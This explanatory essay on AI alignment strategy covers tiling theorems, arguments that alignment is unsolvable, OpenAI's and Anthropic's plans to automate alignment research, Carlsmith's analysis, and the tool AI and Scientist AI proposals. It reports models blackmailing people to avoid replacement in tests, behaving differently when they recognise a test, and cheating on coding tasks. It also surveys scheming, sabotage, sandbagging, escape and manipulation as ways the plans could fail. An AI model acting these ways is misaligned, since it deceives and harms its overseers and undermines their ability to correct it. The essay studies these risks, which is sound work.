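### Partial ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft, which they had refined at two MIRI workshops with other mathematicians. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, uses *tiling* to describe agents that approve building agents very like themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

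A technique from this line of research lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a number, κ, whose value nobody specifies. When a successor proves that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, the parent may conclude only that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps. The parent then adds its own step and again has a proof for κ steps. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the parent's conclusion is slightly weaker than what the successor proved. But the technique works only for goals that can be counted in steps this way, and it doesn't seem to explain why the agent should trust its own reasoning.

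An AI can also fail by trusting its successors too much. Suppose an AI's goal is for somebody to press a button eventually, no matter when. It reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so it can leave the button alone today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A satisfactory theory has to let an AI trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that it puts off its goal forever.

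Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that probabilistic agents tile (recounted in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). Soares and Fallenstein were less hopeful in 2014, reporting that many of the same obstacles carried over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics.

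Part of the difficulty is that ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A real reasoner might know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will land in, because working it out would take too long. Similarly, an AI may have its successor's source code and still not know what the successor will do.

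*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a theory of this kind of uncertainty. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise offer someone a set of bets that they would accept and be certain to lose money on. But a bookmaker who has done more calculation can win money from anyone, however rational. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required only that a reasoner's beliefs not be *easy* to exploit, which depends on how complex a betting strategy is and how much computation it needs. According to Demski and colleagues, the resulting reasoner has many desirable properties, including some related to reasoning about itself.

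Logical induction still isn't a theory of stable agents. Demski and colleagues note that the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to think. The theory also lacks a suitable way of making decisions. Demski tried to add one in earlier work with Martín Soto, but the result was "not a very good one" and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

### The tiling theorems of 2025 and after

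Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A property tiles if an agent's earlier selves trust its later selves to keep it.

An agent can fail this test even if its goals never change. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth

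0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

But once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, and an agent following either of the two best-known decision theories will refuse. If it could rewrite itself before the flip, it would turn itself into an agent that pays. An agent following *updateless decision theory* does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays and has no reason to rewrite itself before the flip.

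In Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem, an agent's policy is a list of what it would do in response to each observation. They assume that reward depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, some policy without it produces the same behaviour and so has the same expected value. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy in one enormous calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust.

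Their third theorem is more realistic. The agent decides as each observation comes in, and knows only that its other choices will follow the same rule. To prove it, they had to assume that each self-modification changes exactly one response and can't force another self-modification. They also had to assume that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that this last assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

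The theorem also shows only that an agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. The agent may still be indifferent, and the theorem doesn't rule out an indifferent agent removing a safeguard. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer much practical advice.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their work, relaxes the assumption of chess-like foresight. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, then modifying itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. Under further assumptions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

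This is progress, but a guarantee about average error doesn't rule out a single catastrophe. If an agent makes a ruinous change at step 10, step 100, step 1,000, and so on, its average error still shrinks to zero. Demski and colleagues had already noticed another problem, which is that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

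More recent work on language models has a weaker goal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the Löbian obstacle with *Rice's theorem*, which implies that no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. The paper proposes replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be sensible engineering, but it does not provide what the Singularity Institute wanted, assurance that would last through the whole series of changes.

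### What even a perfect proof would leave out

Even a tiling theorem with none of these weaknesses would not show that the AI's goal was a good one, since harmful goals can be just as stable. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a superintelligence that reliably pursues a cure for cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects, and a proof of stability would guarantee that it kept doing this.

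Even a decent goal can be a bad one to make permanent. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested having the AI do what people would tell it to do if they knew what it knew and could think as fast. But an AI proved to be stable would also keep any mistake in how somebody defined that instruction.

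An AI can also do worse without any change in its goals. In a result from *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a self-improving system's true score drifts downwards because the system is optimizing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real objective. A correct proof that the goals stayed the same would not rule out this decline.

A proof of stability would also have to account for the physical world. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant, and a proof about the simulated circuit would not have covered it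 either. Even on the nearly deterministic chips that gave Yudkowsky and colleagues hope, a proof about code does not rule out the occasional hardware fault, or an AI that finds an unexpected use for its hardware.

The proof might also contain a mistake. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, including one that an AI wrote, which makes this the easiest of the gaps to close. But the computer checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so it will still accept a proof whose definition of "safe" is wrong.

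The biggest gap for present purposes is that nobody knows how to apply such a proof to a trained neural network. The theorems describe an agent that works out the expected value of each option and takes the best one. Nobody can identify the utility function a language model is maximising, if it has one. When a model helps to build its successor, the result is typically a new network with billions of different parameters, which is far more change than in a theorem that allows one changed response at a time. A proof that an agent doesn't *want* to change its goals also offers little protection if training changes them anyway.

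### Whether there is a finished theory to wait for

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argues that these gaps are permanent. Großmann disputes the idea that people can solve alignment once and then safely carry on, and finds that idea in MIRI's call to halt development until alignment has been solved. If Großmann is right, the finished theory that some people are waiting for will never come.

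The first claim is that alignment has no well-defined target. People's values differ and change over time, and AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. Großmann considers the reply that AI could follow principles chosen by a fair process, but answers that this just moves the problem to defining a fair process.

That is true, but the new problem might be easier. Much of what theory-first advocates want to prove also has little to do with contested values. People who disagree about abortion or taxes can still agree that an AI should not secretly disable its off switch. Großmann concedes that people can specify targets for narrow tasks, so this claim is mainly an objection to a complete theory of what is good for humanity.

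The second claim is that even with a definite target, nobody can guarantee that a complex AI will meet it wherever people use it. Großmann cites results from computer science to support this. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take impossibly long on large networks in the worst case. A 2026 paper by Ayushi Agarwal shows that, for systems that can run any computation, no algorithm can always decide whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property, and no finite set of observations can generally certify one over an unlimited range of inputs.

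These results are about the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether every possible program will eventually stop, but anyone can see that a program that counts down from ten will stop. Engineers avoid such limits by writing programs that they know how to verify. Soares and Fallenstein likewise called for an agent architecture that is "alignable in the first place", rather than a way to certify any program they were given.

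This reply is much weaker for the systems that developers build. Developers choose training methods that make a network capable, with little regard for whether anyone can prove things about it. Großmann's pessimism seems justified for those networks. Somebody may prove useful facts about a small network or a restricted task, but a proof that a frontier model will behave well in every situation looks unattainable. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI avoid part of this problem by relying on a formal model of the world, but Großmann points out that their guarantees are only as good as that model.

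Großmann adds that rare failures become common at scale. A hypothetical system that fails once in ten million uses will fail about a hundred times a day if people use it a billion times a day. This is a serious problem for alignment that is merely very good. A valid proof would reduce the problem by ruling out the failures it covers, so Großmann's point is a reason to want proofs where people can get them.

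The third claim is that aligned systems could still do harm together. Großmann cites experiments by Shen and colleagues (2026) with models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives Claude. Organisations of several such models met business goals more effectively than single models did, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less well. Großmann admits that none of the studies cited for this point shows that the individual models were perfectly aligned. Since the early theorists had never promised that good motives would produce good outcomes, they could accept most of this claim. It shows that people would need more than a theory of alignment, but they could still need the theory first.

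Together, the three claims make it unreasonable to wait for a complete and permanent solution that covers any AI anybody might train. Forbidding powerful AI until such a solution exists would amount to a permanent ban, which some people on the theory-first side would accept. Großmann concludes instead that people should stop treating alignment as something to finish and put more effort now into monitoring AI's effects and making institutions more resilient.

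Neither lesson makes it safer to rely on an unproven AI for alignment research. If no final theory exists, an AI can't supply one, and any document presented as one would deserve suspicion. The AI could still produce smaller results, such as a proof about one component or a repair for one fault, and people would have to keep asking for more.

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein asked for a precise account of the problem a system is supposed to solve and an account of why a particular system solves it, rather than a finished theory. They thought only the first could come before practical smarter-than-human systems existed. Großmann's results about verification don't bear on whether people can state the problem precisely. The claim about unclear targets does, but it is weakest against modest targets such as shutting down when told to.

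## The case for letting AI help before the theory is settled

Some of the earliest critics of the theory-first approach took the danger of unfriendly AI seriously but thought the theory would arrive too late. Shane Legg made this objection in 2008 in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He later added that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many and had chosen a harder version of the problem while using fewer of the available methods. He concluded that the group was unlikely to finish first, so its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

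That conclusion follows only if the theory is useless to whoever finishes first. Another reader later suggested combining Yudkowsky's theory with another team's design, but Yudkowsky's reply to Legg makes this look difficult. He wrote that "Do the right thing" is not a module but the AI itself, and that Friendly AI research is AI research with large regions of possible designs ruled out as unstable. If he was right, nobody could attach the finished theory to an AI that worked on other principles, and finishing late would matter even more.

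Legg had also warned that theorists without a concrete design would miss important things. That warning has held up well, since nobody knows how to apply the theorists' results to the networks that developers later trained. But nobody in 2008 could have been confident about which design developers would use.

### What the 2013 calculation assumes

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), by Kaj Sotala and a co-author, compares a theoretical programme (0.10) with practical safety measures (0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16). Sotala and his co-author expected teams free to use imperfect methods to win the race to general AI. They also thought that engineers would have to add shortcuts and compromises to any mathematically perfect design, so even a Friendly AI would need practical safeguards.

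The result depends heavily on how well the practical measures work. If they have a 40% chance of success, they are the better option as long as success gives more than a 25% chance of safety, since 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Yudkowsky's estimate of zero would reverse the result.

People can also pursue both programmes. If the two are independent and either one would be enough, the chance of a safe outcome is 1 − (0.90 × 0.84) ≈ 0.24. Sotala and his co-author wanted the two to proceed in parallel, but accepted that the Singularity Institute, as almost the only group working on the theory, might do best to stick to theory.

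The calculation also assumes that AI will improve slowly enough for practical measures to have a chance. Sotala and his co-author accepted that a long-shot theory would be the only option if the first general AI was certain to improve itself explosively. They doubted anyone could be that sure, but even a 70% chance would matter. If practical measures can work only in the other 30% of cases, and the original estimates didn't allow for this, their chance of success falls from 0.16 to 0.30 × 0.16 ≈ 0.05, about half the theory's.

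The most important assumption is that somebody will build the AI anyway. The calculation treats a failed theory as a disaster, just like a failed safeguard. If people could wait to build the AI until they had a working theory, a failed theory would only mean going without the AI's benefits. MIRI's later call to stop development therefore answers the calculation, provided somebody could enforce a stop.

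The essay also contains an early version of the idea of letting AI help before it has been proved safe. If progress were slow enough, people might build imperfect general AIs and use them to make later ones safe, either by running tests on the early AIs or by having them work on the problem. Sotala and his co-author wrote that the AI researchers Goertzel and Pitt had already urged this approach.

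### How bootstrapping would work

Bootstrapping needs a first AI helper, about as capable as a human alignment researcher, that developers have made trustworthy enough with existing methods and weaker AI tools. At each later handover, the current helper must be able to find methods that work on an AI more capable than itself, and it must share them rather than withhold or sabotage them. People must be able to tell good results from bad ones. The methods must keep working in situations the developers never tested, and the research must be ready before developers deploy the new AI.

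The plan resembles a mathematical proof by induction. A mathematician proves a statement for every positive whole number by showing that it is true of 1 and that, if it is true of any number, it is true of the next. Developers have no comparable guarantee that one successful handover will lead to another. If the first three go well, that is some evidence that the fourth will too, but not much if something important changes in between. The most likely such change is that AI systems start doing things people can no longer follow.

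Developers can make each handover easier by making the new AI only slightly more capable, but they then need more handovers. As a simplification, suppose capability is a single number and the developers want to multiply it by ten. This takes 13 handovers if each AI is 20% more capable than the last, or four if each is twice as capable. If each of the 13 handovers independently has a 99% chance of going well, the chance that all of them do is about 88%. Four handovers give roughly the same overall chance at 97% each. Small steps are therefore safer only if they reduce the risk of each handover by a larger factor than they increase the number of handovers.

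### The alignment MVP and Superalignment

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, set out this plan in March 2022 in "A minimal viable product for alignment", a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He thought people might be unable to find a complete solution on their own, but that it might be easier to build an AI that could do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Even if the AI were no cleverer than those experts, it would work faster and could run in many copies. Developers could then buy more alignment research, which a shortage of talented people had limited.

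OpenAI adopted the plan on a large scale the following year. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" first, then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power.

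To align this first researcher, the team planned to use AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone, and to study how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI wrote that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convince other researchers the problem has been solved. This standard is much closer to a safety case than to a proof of stability, but it is still demanding because alignment researchers disagree about much.

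OpenAI also promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and the company disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of these people said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 report in the *New Yorker*, put the team's share at around 1–2%.

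OpenAI said other research groups would absorb the work, Quartz reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, wrote that safety needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical approaches to future ones.

The team had published some research by then, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But it never built the automated researcher, so its end is weak evidence about whether bootstrapping would work. The episode does show that a developer can announce the plan and then not provide the resources for it.

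### Anthropic's version of the plan

Leike now works at Anthropic, and his plan is much the same. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly". He wants to build a model that is as good at alignment research as Anthropic's researchers, and that they trust to do it well more than they trust themselves.

Leike gives two reasons why aligning a human-level model to do alignment research should be easier than aligning superintelligence. First, researchers can understand what the model is doing, because alignment research is their own field. Second, if people can work out how to align superintelligence, a model as good as they are must be able to as well.

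The second reason depends on that "if". Someone who thinks the problem is beyond human researchers has no reason to expect more from a model that only matches them. The argument works better against the worry that people will run out of time, because many fast copies of such a model could do years of research in much less time.

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude models took over much of the alignment team's practical work. People wrote most of the team's research code by hand at the start of the year, but Claude was writing almost all of it by the end. Claude could also run standard experiments mostly by itself, and did most of the transcript reading. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed the brainstorming interview that the team gives job candidates. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

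Leike was also encouraged by how the models behaved. Anthropic tests this by having an AI agent put a model in a difficult scenario and try to make it misbehave, for example by telling it that it will soon be shut down unless people come to harm. A separate model then judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025. Earlier models would often blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Leike reports that, after some fairly simple additions to the training, the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

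Leike calls the measure "very imperfect", and one obvious weakness is that a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Anthropic found a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. Removing it made the model less aware of being tested and also less misaligned. Leike concluded that this awareness probably had only a minor effect on the overall trend.

This is good evidence that developers can fix faults they know how to produce on demand, but weaker evidence about everything else. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, still often tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks. Leike himself describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce.

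Anthropic has made less progress on fuzzy tasks, which are hard to score, despite spending much of 2025 researching how to supervise them. Leike hopes to work around this. Many parts of alignment research already have a usable score, and Anthropic found that its AI agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Where there is no good score, models could run many experiments and repeat the ones with the most interesting results many times.

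Leike adds that even if models never acquire good research taste, automating the engineering would help enormously, because researchers spend only a small part of their time on questions of taste. He seems right that this would speed up research, but a decision that takes an afternoon can determine whether the next six months of work are useful, so taste may still be a large part of the problem.

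### Why human researchers may be too slow

The most thorough argument for letting AI help before the theory is settled comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He starts with two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and another in which it speeds up the work of making AI safe. He most fears scenarios in which the first loop runs at full speed while the second depends on human researchers, who are slow and few. They would not have time to do the work unless alignment turns out to need very little of it.

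Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. On one, people do all the alignment research themselves. On the other, they first build an alignment MVP and continue with its help. He argues that whenever the first route is open, the second is open too:

1. Suppose people could align a superintelligence by themselves.
2. Aligning a weaker AI that matches the best human researchers should be no harder, so they could do that as well.
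3. With that AI's help, they could still finish the original job.

But people might be able to build the alignment MVP without being able to build the aligned superintelligence, and then only the second route would work.

This argument is about whether each route can succeed, and leaves out how dangerous it is to try. People who do all the research themselves don't need to run thousands of copies of a capable AI whose goals they are unsure of, and are less likely to adopt a bad theory because an AI made it sound convincing. If there were no hurry, it might be better to stay on the slower route as long as possible. Carlsmith largely agrees. He writes that if AI development were extremely restrained, it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the most trusted labour, which would plausibly be human for a while. Even then, he thinks it might be better to aim for an alignment MVP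 than directly for superintelligence.

His case therefore relies heavily on time being short. He has considered other ways to get more time, or to need less of it. Alignment might be easy, or powerful AI might be a long way off. Governments might agree to a long pause. AI might help people develop uploading, which he calls *whole brain emulation*, and the copied minds could then do the research at high speed. He supports some of these efforts but thinks it would be unwise to count on any of these possibilities.

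People using an alignment MVP could keep checking its research and step in when they found a problem. Carlsmith distinguishes this from *hand-off*, the point at which people no longer contribute anything important to the safety or quality of the research. He notes that Josh Clymer's 2025 analysis is about a milestone closer to hand-off, an AI that developers trust enough to replace human researchers. He also cites Marius Hobbhahn's work on how much effort should go into automating safety research now and how much into doing it directly, but doesn't propose a split.

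### Experiments before concepts

Carlsmith would automate some kinds of alignment research before others, depending on how people can tell whether the work is good.

The easiest kind has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats. The next kind resembles ordinary science. One of his examples is an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. No single number measures how good an experiment like this is, but other researchers can repeat it, propose explanations and test what those explanations predict. Scientists have a good record of reaching agreement this way.

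People have to judge *conceptual* research mainly by thinking and arguing about it, because they can't rely on experiments or formal proof. Carlsmith counts much of philosophy as conceptual in this sense, along with attempts to predict the distant future. In alignment, his examples include Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical induction and the overall approach to AI safety that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions.

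People have a much worse record of settling conceptual questions than experimental ones, so Carlsmith expects AI help with conceptual questions to be harder to trust. He would start with experimental research. Researchers can also run experiments on AI models far faster than biologists can grow cells, and the experiments often need less computing power than those that make AI more capable. They could need more if, for example, initial training turned out to produce scheming models, because researchers might then have to repeat the most compute-intensive part of training many times.

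Once AI systems can do experimental alignment research as well as the best people, developers could use them to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, they might run thousands of experiments on how a model's behaviour on easy tasks carries over to harder ones, or on how to detect scheming. Carlsmith claims that people would then be in a much better position to trust AI with the conceptual questions.

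This order leaves one conceptual problem at the start. Before developers rely on the first alignment MVP, they have to judge from many kinds of evidence whether it is safe enough, and no experiment can replace that judgement. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem but is "cautiously optimistic" that people can solve it without major conceptual advances.

Many people on the theory-first side think experiments can't settle the most important question: what a superintelligence would do once it could take over. Nobody can safely run that test. Carlsmith replies that people often make good predictions about situations they haven't tested. For example, he could be confident that his acquaintance Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he had never handed Bob one.

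Soares's mock dictator, also called Bob, is a harder case. Control of the army gives him a new way to do harm, as a knife would, but it also removes a reason to behave well. Carlsmith agrees that an AI might undermine its tests, and expects further experiments to help.

Carlsmith is more persuasive about understanding. Engineers needed to understand physics deeply to build rockets and nuclear reactors, but they could test most of that understanding as they went along. Needing a deep understanding of superintelligence doesn't by itself mean that people must get it through untestable theory. Carlsmith also doesn't think that people have to be the ones who understand superintelligence, because AI systems may be building it by then.

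### How the plan could fail

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but he also lists many ways it could go wrong.

| What goes wrong | How it happens | Carlsmith's response |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not capable enough | No AI can match the best alignment researchers before one becomes able to escape human control | Unlikely, because an AI able to escape control would probably be able to do the research too |
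| Too little data or preparation | Alignment is a young field with few experts and examples, and nobody builds the right tools or training | Do the work, though a lack of data might be a more fundamental barrier |
| People misjudge the research | The AI flatters its judges or cheats, or they can't tell what to think of its work | Begin with research that people can test |
| Scheming | The AI sabotages its research, deliberately does less than it can, or tries to escape | Prevent or detect scheming, or accept only work that people can check very thoroughly |
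| Time or resources run out | People have an alignment MVP but don't use it enough before a more dangerous AI arrives | Slow down AI development and provide more staff and computing power |
| The research is not enough | Even a large amount of research at the level of the best people doesn't solve the problem | Don't build superintelligence, or find a way to enhance human researchers |

He thinks the practical failures are extremely serious and has no clever solution to them. Successfully automating alignment research would not remove the need to slow down, because trying to do all of it during an explosion in AI capabilities would still be very dangerous.

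He also thinks that getting research out of an AI known to be scheming should frighten people, and that they should first look for another plan. If they do it at all, they should do it only temporarily and aim to learn enough to rule out scheming in later systems.

Some of these failures would be less harmful if people noticed them. AI systems that never became good enough to solve alignment might still produce evidence that the problem was too hard, which could help persuade governments and companies to stop. But an unnoticed failure would be worse than having no help from AI, because developers would go ahead with too much confidence.

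### Safe enough for the job

People who favour using AI before it has been proved safe answer the charge of circularity by arguing that a helper only has to be safe enough for its own job. The harm an AI can do depends on its abilities, what it has access to and whether people review its work before using it. A model about as capable as a good scientist, with no internet access and with people reading what it writes, might be safe enough to use even if the same training methods would produce a disastrous superintelligence.

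Carlsmith similarly argues that people may not need many new ideas about alignment to build an AI that can develop them, just as they don't need to make great advances in physics to build an AI that does physics. He accepts that the plan would be circular if building the first alignment MVP took so much conceptual work that people needed one to do it.

The comparison with physics is imperfect because making an AI trustworthy is itself part of alignment, whereas an AI can be a trustworthy physicist even if nobody knows what dark matter is. People therefore need to solve part of alignment before they can trust an AI to help with the rest. Carlsmith acknowledges that someone might think this part contains almost all of the difficulty, but he doubts it because he expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own. If he is right, the first AI helper is much easier to align than a superintelligence,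 but it still has a great deal left to solve.

Helping with alignment is also more dangerous than the helper's own abilities suggest. If an AI makes a mistake in ordinary capabilities research, a training run may fail and people can try again, but Carlsmith notes that they might not get to try again after a mistake in a safety case for a very powerful AI. Cutting off the helper's internet access doesn't reduce this risk, because the harm would come from people following its advice.

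To be safe enough for the job, an AI therefore has to give advice that people have good reason to rely on. Leike's own standard, a model that researchers trust more than themselves, reflects this. Meeting it requires much less than a proof that an AI's goals will survive a million changes to its code, but much more than an AI that is too weak to escape.

Carlsmith also points out that the early theorists relied on AI to do some of the work. He counts their self-improving seed AI as a form of automated alignment research. On his reading, much of the resistance to such research is about how much progress people must make on alignment themselves before handing the work to AI. These critics think current plans would hand it over too early.

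## Helpers limited by design or held to checkable answers

Several proposals aim to get help from an AI that hasn't been proved safe without relying on its good intentions. Some limit the AI to answering questions. Others limit what people accept from it, for example to mathematical proofs that a simple program can check. All of them require people to solve something first, but how much varies a lot.

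### Tool AI

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued about the Singularity Institute's work with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought the work valuable. In the transcript by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky asks why a computer that could work out the effects of different actions shouldn't simply report them. His model was Google Maps, which shows a driver a route, changes it on request and never drives the car. A general version would take four steps:

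1. Work out what the user wants.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action.
3. Score each outcome by how well it meets the user's goal.
4. Report the best action and its likely consequences.

Karnofsky thought only the second step required anything beyond existing people and computers, and asked Tallinn which step worried him. Tallinn chose the second. If someone asked the machine an extremely hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, parts of it would be working towards an answer, and the machine might know more physics than its designers. Tallinn wanted to know what would stop the calculation from having harmful side effects.

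He also thought people could easily turn such a tool into something that acts, using only a short "master program" that keeps asking for the best next step and carries it out. His example question was which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Groups with competing machines would be under pressure to do something similar, because waiting for a person to read each answer wastes time.

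Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be dangerous, but mainly because of its owner. A greedy owner could use it to take over the world, and research on friendliness wouldn't prevent that. An owner with good intentions could ask it for weapons or cures without letting it rewrite itself. Karnofsky also made an early version of the case for using AI's help before it has been proved safe, since he expected people working with such a tool to take up the Singularity Institute's own questions and quickly get much further than the Institute had.

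Tallinn also wanted to use early versions of an AI to develop later ones, much as programmers use a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) to compile its own code. But he thought this made recursive self-improvement more likely. Karnofsky saw the process as people designing and using tools, which seemed to him very different from a machine rewriting itself on its own.

Karnofsky and Tallinn were each partly right. Today's language models became very good at answering questions without rewriting their own code, as Karnofsky expected. Developers then put them in loops that prompt the model for an action, carry it out and return the result, and sold them as agents. These loops are very close to Tallinn's master program.

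Karnofsky made the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), where he complained that the Institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that somebody would have to turn into mathematics. A tool must choose which explanation to show, so it needs a rule for ranking explanations.

He gave a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that the patient will certainly die soon. In despair, the patient commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the report was accurate. If the designers reward good outcomes instead of accurate reports, they will reward the tool for false reports whenever believing them would lead to a better outcome.

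People might also be unable to check the suggestion. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, they may not be able to confirm that the protein will fold into the right shape. Yudkowsky accepted that a tool that never modified itself would avoid one set of problems. But he thought its designers would need nearly the same skills as the builders of a Friendly AI, because they would still have to specify, for instance, which part of the AI's model of the world was "the user".

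### The 2013 conversation

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the argument in person on 27 October 2013. The other speakers were Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director; Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics (MIRI, 2014). Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had also been on the 2011 phone call, in which Tallinn compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that people understood the situation so poorly that their attempts might set the bomb off.

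In 2013 Karnofsky accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems in Friendly AI, but he wanted to wait until they had better AI to help. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he thought the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky objected that AI might improve too quickly for anyone to use the better tools in time. He also doubted that people could build tools that were both extremely helpful with these problems and safe.

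Asked whether an oracle could have no goals at all, Yudkowsky said "maybe", but that it would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. He expected people and AI systems to build advanced AI together, but a system without goals would have no design goals, so it couldn't help to design itself and the programmers would have to understand every part on their own. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that programmers already had help from compilers and from Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. Amodei suggested that people could build a collection of such tools and test each one as much as they wanted.

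Yudkowsky also imagined people asking a tool for the code to run a facility that makes proteins to cure malaria. The code contains a small AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The tool has hidden nothing, but its explanation is too hard to follow, so people run the code anyway.

Amodei thought they could catch this by having the tool print its predictions of the future, since a world with a new, unconstrained AI would soon look very different from one with only a protein factory. Yudkowsky agreed that this could work, unless somebody had disabled the check by stopping the tool from looking more than a year ahead, as a sensible precaution against long-term planning.

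Amodei had further ideas for reducing manipulation, such as letting the tool keep very little memory between questions. Yudkowsky replied that if a tool can design a wing, forget everything and then design the rest of the plane to fit, whatever led it to manipulate people the first time will do so again. Amodei then suggested a more precise limit, that the tool should not consider how the person reading its answer will react to it.

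Yudkowsky doubted that a powerful system would keep to such a limit, because predicting people's reactions is useful for so many things. But the two nearly agreed on what mattered most. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved easier than he expected, it would be because people found it easier to see what an AI was thinking, and Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes something similar to tool AI for the era of machine learning. Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning, thinks the main danger comes from AI systems that pursue goals of their own. His *Scientist AI* would explain the world without trying to change it. It would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the data, and the second part would use those theories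 to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to questions.

The system is supposed to keep every theory that fits the evidence, which matters for safety. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to a theory on which some action is harmless, and 30% to another on which the action has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk is

0.70 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03.

A system that kept only its favourite theory would report no risk at all.

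Bengio and colleagues want to use a Scientist AI for research, including on how to make more powerful AI safe. They also suggest using it as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions, because small risks add up even if every estimate is exactly right.

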